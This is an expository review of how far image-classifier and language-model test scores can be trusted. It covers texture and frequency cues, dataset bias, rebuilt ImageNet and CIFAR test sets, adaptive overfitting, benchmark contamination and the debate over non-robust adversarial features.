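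Two experiments seem to give conflicting results about how well fine detail predicts labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on complete images. With the split at a radius of 12, the network trained on low frequencies reached 75.2% accuracy, and the one trained on high frequencies reached 10.0%, the same as guessing. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images with almost everything but the highest frequencies removed, and it reached more than 50% accuracy across a thousand classes.

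The choice of test images probably explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues filtered their test images the same way as their training images. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested their high-frequency network on complete images, which were full of low-frequency content absent from its training data. Fine detail can therefore predict labels well within a dataset, even if a network trained only on detail fails on complete images.

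High-frequency detail also seems to play some part in adversarial examples. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial changes to an ordinary network's inputs were concentrated at higher frequencies than those for an adversarially trained one. Wang, Wu and colleagues smoothed the first-layer weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network to make it less sensitive to high frequencies, but this offered little protection. Its accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. The smoothing was crude and affected only one layer, so this is weak evidence against high-frequency cues as a major cause.

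### Texture or shape?

Surface cues can also be plainly visible. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. A ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

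Texture and other local patterns are enough for a fairly high score on ImageNet. One network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so could not learn how distant parts of an object fit together, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of test images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet image with the style of a randomly chosen painting. When they trained and tested the same kind of network on these stylised images, its top-five score was 10.0%.

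They also trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on both versions of ImageNet. The table again gives top-five accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Stylised test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylised | 82.6% | 79.0% |

This resembles the asymmetry that Jo and Bengio found. A network trained without reliable textures could still use what it had learned when they returned, but one trained with them mostly failed when they disappeared. The network trained on stylised images also performed better under every kind of distortion tested except blurring, though it had trained on none of them. Changing the training data can therefore make a network more robust to changes that the data did not include.

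In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that texture is the main cue. They point out that the second object's texture covered the background of the mixed images as well as the object, and that these textures often included pieces of outline. They also argue that even if a network prefers texture when texture and shape conflict, it may not depend on texture in ordinary images.

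They therefore weakened one cue at a time. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces in each image while mostly preserving the edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. The last three columns show how much of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Accuracy on unaltered images | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
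|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, but the two treatments were not equally strong. By their measures, very similar smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also created artificial edges between the pieces. The difference between 79.5% and 27.6% therefore exaggerates how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture.

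The shuffling result is still hard to reconcile with a strong texture bias. Shuffling preserves nearly all the texture, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also question the original test, because people often disagreed about which texture its images contained. They made new images with clearer cues, taking shapes from ten kinds of object and textures from ten others. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 with the new images and 0.77 with the old ones. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, the networks that responded more strongly to both cues tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers chose classes with especially distinctive shapes or textures, so the preference may differ for other classes.

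Together, these studies considerably weaken the claim that CNNs rely mainly on texture. But Jo and Bengio's argument does not require the cue to be texture, and the results of Burgert and colleagues support its central point. On unaltered images, the basic ResNet-50 was almost as accurate as people and slightly more accurate than the modern version. It did much worse than either when the pieces of an image were moved, which could not have been predicted from its score on unaltered images.

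### Tests under shift can share the same cues

Changing the test images reveals a surface cue only if the change disrupts that cue. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a network to recognise a class. They found these sets, which they call frequency shortcuts, in both CNNs and transformers.

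The strongest example was the class "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete images of window screens, but 94% of the same images after the researchers removed all but the chosen frequencies. These figures cover only images of window screens, so the second would be just as high if the filter made every image look like a window screen. It may therefore overstate how much the network relies on those frequencies in ordinary images.

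Classes with frequency shortcuts generally had higher accuracy than other classes on ImageNet's own test images. They kept this advantage on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and on images with added noise, blur or weather effects. But they did worse on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attribute this to texture, which noise and blur largely preserve but cartoons do not. A network could therefore do well on several kinds of new or altered images while still relying on the same cue.

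Adversarial examples also affected the shortcut classes less. When a single-step attack changed pixel values by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, networks were more accurate on these classes than on the others. The comparison is rough, because many shortcut classes were easier to begin with and the attack is weak. Still, it suggests that a superficial cue can survive small perturbations, whereas Jo and Bengio's explanation of adversarial examples requires superficial cues that small perturbations easily destroy.

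### Networks that can name the dataset

If image collections were unbiased samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which collection a picture came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million images from each classified new images by source with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse as many labelled examples as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

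As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. When the sets were small, the network could memorise which set each image belonged to, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level. An ordinary split into training and test sets is also random, so comparing the two parts cannot show how the collection differs from others.

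It is less clear which cues the network used. Liu and He argue that the cues go beyond low-level traces such as compression artefacts. When they shrank all the training and test images to 32 by 32 pixels, a network still reached 68.4% accuracy. The features the networks learned also helped somewhat with recognising objects. A simple classifier built on them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

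Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of networks' accuracy at identifying an image's dataset to image size. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves traces that a network can detect. In their experiments, networks could identify the dataset even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. When the researchers grouped real images by content, using features from a network trained to ignore such traces, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

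The generated patterns show that traces of resizing can be enough to identify a dataset, but they don't show that networks use only those traces. The grouping result is weaker evidence that the collections have similar content, because the method groups images by their largest differences, such as animals versus buildings, and could miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections.

Even a cue that identifies a dataset perfectly may not affect an object classifier's test score. If resizing left the same trace on every class, the trace would not help a network tell ships from cars. But if most of the ships came from one website and most of the cars from another, and each site's resizing left a different trace, the trace would predict the label in both the training and test sets.

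## How well do test scores hold up on newly collected data?

One way to check a test score is to collect new images by the same procedure and test the model again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split any fall in accuracy into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score).

A is the model's accuracy over an unlimited supply of images from the old source, and A′ is the same for the new source.

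- The adaptivity gap, old score − A, is positive if the model or its designers have fitted the particular images in the old test set.
- The distribution gap, A − A′, is positive if the new images are systematically harder for the model.
- Sampling error, A′ − new score, comes from chance and is small on a large test set.

Both an adaptivity gap and copies of training images in the test set make the old score an inaccurate measure of performance on the original data source, but a distribution gap does not.

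### Near-duplicates of training images

A network can classify a test image from memory if its training set contains almost the same picture. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. They treated exact copies, differently processed versions of one photograph, and pictures with barely noticeable differences as duplicates. They then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the web collection both datasets came from.

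| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Duplicates as a share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Error of a ResNet-110 on all test images | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Its error on images with a duplicate in the training set | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error after replacement, six networks | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

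The paper's abstract gives a drop of 9% to 14%, but this is a relative increase in errors, not a fall in percentage points.

Even the small rise in error on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect of memory, because the replacement images were harder. The ResNet-110 made about 51 more errors once the images were replaced. If its answers on the remaining images did not change, it misclassified at least 51 of the roughly 325 new images, or about 16%, compared with about 5.4% of the images that stayed. If the new images had been as hard as the rest, its error would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.5.

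The duplicates hardly affected comparisons between networks. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks with almost identical error rates (3.89% and 3.90%) swapped ranks. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which studied networks first trained on much larger image collections, reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results.

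### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. If they kept whatever changes raised the score, their models might have come to suit those particular images, a problem called adaptive overfitting. To look for it, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the procedures that had produced the originals.

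CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. The candidate images came from Tiny Images and were chosen to match CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two members of the research team labelled them, following the original instructions.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period to the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select every picture of a given class. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, which gave the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2.

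Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than sampling error can explain. The table lists some of the models from most to least accurate. The random-features model and AlexNet are much older designs than the models at the top.

| Dataset and model | Old test set | New test set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
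| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

### Why the ranking counts against adaptive overfitting

Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If much of their advantage had come from fitting those images, it would have shrunk or vanished on new ones, and a model with 98% on the old test might have done no better on the new test than one with 93%. Instead, the order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues summarise the results with two straight lines:

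CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore went with about 1.7 points on the new one.

A slope above 1 does not prove that better models cope better with new images, because a model with few errors has fewer borderline images to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model rose less than twofold, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

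Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount for every classifier. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the main results of Recht and colleagues, it fell by 0.42 to 0.47, with no trend from weak models to strong ones. A uniform increase in difficulty therefore fits the CIFAR-10 results very well.

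On ImageNet, scores fell by 0.31 to 0.36, with slightly larger drops for the most accurate models. A little adaptive overfitting could explain that, but so could a wider range of difficulty in the new images.

The ranking cannot rule out adaptive overfitting that inflated every model's score equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say testing for it would probably require new images from exactly the same distribution.

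A standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell almost exactly on the line for the other models, so its resistance to small perturbations gave it no extra protection against this shift.

### How noisy judgements made ImageNet-V2 harder

Small choices in data collection can change accuracy a great deal. Recht and colleagues made two other versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same candidate pictures, using ones that more workers had selected. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the average selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points lower when it was 0.85, and 2.1 points higher when it was 0.93.

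*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the 0.73 version was harder than Recht and colleagues intended. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would select a picture. The paper compares the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two sets have identical records. But the fair coins will land heads only half the time when flipped again.

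The Flickr candidates were on average less clear examples of their class than the original ImageNet images, which had already passed a selection. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely to have been lucky. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. With n workers per picture, the matched set is a mixture in which a share

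(α + β) / (n + α + β)

still has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, this share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the bias by showing each image from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. They also paid and screened their workers differently from the first study, so they checked the first study's data too. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

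Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match the new selection frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Better models therefore kept their full advantage on the new images but no longer increased it, which is evidence against strong adaptive overfitting. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, further differences between the images, or differences between workers that the analysis left out.

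This correction does not explain the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the researchers labelled the images themselves. The new images do not seem to be harder for people. In a small test by Recht and colleagues, average human accuracy was about the same on the old images and the new ones that were hardest for models.

### Measuring the effect of test-set reuse directly

Rebuilt test sets always differ a little from the originals, so they cannot cleanly separate adaptive overfitting from a change in the images. Competitions on the website Kaggle separate the two better, because they usually split each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants get a score on the public part after every submission and can tune their models to it. The private part, which comes from the same source, decides the final ranking.

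Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the public and private test sets in 120 competitions. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had large gaps between the two scores, but each of these had a very small test set or a split that was not properly random. One public test set had only 90 examples, and the roughly 4,000 examples in another competition came from only seven people.

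Luck affects scores less on a larger test set. Suppose researchers test 1,000 models that all have a true accuracy of 95% and make independent errors. The best score will exceed 95% by about 2.2 points on average with 1,000 test images, and by about 0.7 points with 10,000. Real models share many of their errors, which makes this gap smaller, but researchers who use each result to design the next model could in principle widen it. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

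Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a model's settings on the test set inflates its test accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, using eight architectures on each. In every run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on either a separate validation set or the test set.

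| Benchmark | Inflation from tuning on the test set |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| MNIST-1D (a one-dimensional version of MNIST) | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| Three small language tasks | 0.2 to 2.8 points |

Tuning every architecture on the test set left the average ranking unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two. When only one architecture was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A ranking can therefore stay the same even when scores are inflated, as long as they are all inflated by about the same amount.

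Thirty random trials are much weaker than years of tuning by a whole field. Still, the CIFAR-10 inflation is tiny compared with the falls of 3 to 15 points on new images. Given this and the Kaggle results, a change in the images explains most of those falls much better than overfitting to the test set does.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

The straight lines for the rebuilt test sets also appear under larger shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models on data that differed from their training source. They plotted each model's accuracy on this data against its accuracy on data from the training source, using the Φ⁻¹ scale. R² measures how closely the models follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

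| Training source and new source | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt test set) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, then ImageNet pictures of the same classes (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, then its test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, then images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, then new camera locations (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | 0.881 |
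| Wildlife photographs, then new camera locations (networks trained from scratch) | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10, then its test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

A high R² means that the fall in accuracy is predictable, but the fall can still be large. Old and new methods mostly followed the same lines, and training longer or on more images from the same source moved a model along the line instead of above it.

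The clearest exception was detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital, where guessing would give 50%.

Miller and colleagues prove that a line should appear in a simple case. Each class follows a normal distribution that varies equally in every direction, and the models are linear. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the class averages in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that random movement is almost at right angles to any model's weights, so it hardly matters, and

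Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

The proof also suggests when the linear relationship should fail. Ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, unlike natural images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The line can also fail to hold under an adversarial attack, because an attacker who knows the models can choose a direction for the shift that is not at right angles to their weights. Test accuracy can therefore predict accuracy under many natural shifts but predict robust accuracy poorly.

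### Equal test scores, different models

A test score is an average, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose 90% of the images in a clinic's test set come from camera A and 10% from camera B. At a new clinic, 20% come from camera A and 80% from camera B.

| | Camera A | Camera B | Original test set | New clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 75% | 93% | 79% |
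| Model 2 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

At the new clinic, model 1 makes three times as many errors as model 2. Reporting accuracy separately for each camera would reveal this difference, but only for cameras in the test set.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an ordinary test but may behave differently elsewhere. Retrained networks should fail in similar ways if they all rely on a surface cue that raises the test score, but underspecified training makes them fail in different ways because the solution each one finds depends on chance.

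To see how much results vary by chance, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. ObjectNet, in the last row, contains photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
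| Strongly reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which would do best on pixelated ones. But pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, far more than the typical difference between networks. Most of the drop was therefore common to all 50 networks, and underspecification explains only the differences between them.

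The same problem appeared in medical imaging. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random start of their final stage of training, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues also found that skin-disease classifiers varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

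These results are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found, which cover models of very different accuracy, from simple classifiers to the best networks. A line can fit that whole range closely without helping to choose among 50 networks whose test scores differ by a fraction of a point.

### Test questions in the training data of language models

Near-duplicates are a larger concern for language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text that may include the questions used to test them, a problem called contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one web training collection and found overlapping text for 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. These figures don't measure how much the overlap raises scores.

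A more direct test is to write new questions in the style of the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but the leading models' accuracy fell little or not at all. The models tested are now several generations old.

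Recent audits of released models rely on less direct evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) judged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions to be contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points, though indirect wording may also make a question harder.

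*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one answer option in each question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. The models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on older public ones. This suggests that they had seen some of the older material, but it does not measure how much that affected their scores. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), newer models showed more contamination on tax-law questions and also answered more of them correctly. Newer models are usually better for other reasons, so this correlation is weak evidence that contamination inflated their scores.

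Experiments that deliberately train models on test questions show how much this can inflate scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a model's training data raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The small model then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%. With only 100 new questions, chance could explain the 7-point gap between the models, but not the small model's 26-point drop.

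Contamination can also raise scores on questions that the model has never seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

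They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but hardly changed on a related benchmark. What the model learned carried over to new questions of the same kind, but apparently not beyond them. The evidence for that limit is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

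In a more realistic test, semantic duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for real training data. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. But the researchers wrote these duplicates for the experiment, and they found no duplicates of MuSR when they searched Olmo 3's own training data. The result therefore shows how much such contamination could raise a score, but the experiment did not measure its effect on any model's published scores.

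## Are predictive cues that people cannot see real knowledge or artefacts?

A network can label new photographs correctly by using patterns that people do not notice, and an attacker can make it mislabel photographs by reversing those patterns. Researchers mostly agree on this but disagree about what the network has learned.

Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns "well-generalizing features" because they predict the labels of images outside the training set. They argue that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive cue. They therefore call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon".

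Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the opposite view in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluding that even classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Jo and Bengio also doubted that such classifiers learn the underlying concepts. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the point with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language.

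### Two meanings of generalisation

The horse Clever Hans could answer new sums as long as the questioner knew the answers and stood in view. Asking him more sums in the same way would not have exposed his reliance on the questioner, but using a questioner who did not know the answers would have.

The two sides of the argument about networks also have different tests in mind. For a feature f and labels y = ±1, "the feature generalises" can mean either of these:

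same-distribution generalisation: E_P[ y · f(x) ] > 0

generalisation under shift: E_Q[ y · f(x) ] > 0 for every source Q in a chosen set

P is the source of the training images. The images an attacker makes are one possible Q, and a non-robust feature fails on them by definition. Ilyas and colleagues can therefore be right that the feature generalises to more data from P, while Goodfellow and colleagues are right that it fails elsewhere. The remaining dispute is whether learning a concept requires success under shift and, if so, under which shifts.

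Choosing the set of shifts is difficult. Including silhouettes rules out colour as a cue, and including extreme close-ups of fur rules out overall shape, though people use both. Learning a concept therefore can't mean using only cues that never fail. It is more reasonable to require that a network still recognise the object when some of its cues fail, as people usually do. Adversarial examples show that ordinary networks often fail to meet this requirement.

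### Non-robust features under other training objectives

Another possible test of a feature is whether it is useful beyond the task that produced it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this test most directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that predicting labels is not enough to make a feature "truly useful", because even a meaningless mark can predict a label if someone plants it in the training images. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

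The researchers used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to make a robust and a non-robust version of both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used an adversarially trained network as the filter for the robust versions and an ordinary network for the non-robust ones. Each non-robust image is an unrelated photograph changed slightly towards the labelled class, by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm.

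Li and colleagues then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary supervised classification. The other three use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

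After the label-free training, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using the labels from the same altered dataset. They tested all the models on ordinary test images. The table uses figures from Li and colleagues and gives each method's accuracy as a fraction of its accuracy when trained on the original images, so 1 means no loss.

| Training objective | CIFAR-10, robust features | CIFAR-10, non-robust features | Tiny-ImageNet, robust features | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features |
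|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion model | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features were slightly more useful than the robust ones for supervised classification but much less useful for the other three objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

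The features may still have been useful despite the low figures. In another of their tests, a classifier built on contrastive learning was 78.5% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If that is typical, a score of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even with the same architecture, but transferred well between different architectures trained with labels. The design of the attack partly explains this gap. With perturbations limited to 4 on the 0–255 scale, an attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. When the researchers simplified the contrastive attack to just push the network's output as far as possible from its original value, accuracy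 fell to 33.2%. They accept that the distinction between objectives "is not absolute".

Robust features did not reliably make networks robust either. Supervised networks trained on one robust version of CIFAR-10 without data augmentation had a robust accuracy of 8.2% against AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. Training on the same images with random flips, crops and colour changes raised this to 20.8%, so robustness depends on how a network learns as well as on which patterns its training data contain.

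### Does failure under another objective make a feature unreal?

A training objective may not reward a network for learning a feature, even when that feature predicts the images' labels. A change of 0.5 in the L2 norm, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, has a mean square of about 0.00008, which is roughly a thousandth of the variance of CIFAR-10 pixel values (about 0.06). A network trained to reconstruct images can do very well without representing such a faint change, especially when an unrelated photograph fills the rest of the picture. Supervised training on the non-robust dataset does reward learning the change, because nothing else in the images predicts the label.

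Contrastive learning can train a network to ignore a real property. If training randomly alters the colours in the two copies of each image, the network learns to give the same output whatever the colour. It may then be poor at telling lemons from limes, even though the difference in their colours is real.

The test can also accept cues that it should reject. The metal token that identified the hospital in chest X-rays was clearly visible, so networks trained to reconstruct the scans might well represent it. The token could then count as "truly useful" under all four objectives, even though it has nothing to do with pneumonia.

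Li and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by reversing the experiment. They extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, starting from random noise so that no unrelated photograph competed with the features. Features from a contrastive network led to 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning. Supervised training had labels this time, so a lack of labels can't explain its low accuracy. Features from a masked-image network led to low accuracy everywhere, including 22.2% with masked image modelling and 21.7% with contrastive learning, so those results are little evidence either way on whether features are specific to one objective.

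Together, the experiments are good evidence that non-robust features are narrower than robust ones, but weaker evidence that non-robust features are unreal. A fairer test would train all four kinds of network on the original images, then fit only the final linear classifier to the non-robust dataset. This would show whether networks trained without labels learn these features from ordinary photographs.

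### Do robust networks carry over better to new tasks?

If fragile patterns are mostly shortcuts for one task, networks that ignore them should adapt better to other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks. For each task, they either trained only a linear classifier on the network's fixed features or continued training the whole network. The table shows results for six of the tasks and the average over all 12.

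| New task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft types | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Dishes of food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
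| Average of 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of that. Without them, the average advantage is 2.7 points. The advantage shrinks to less than one point when the whole network can adapt, perhaps because an ordinary network can then learn whatever it lacked.

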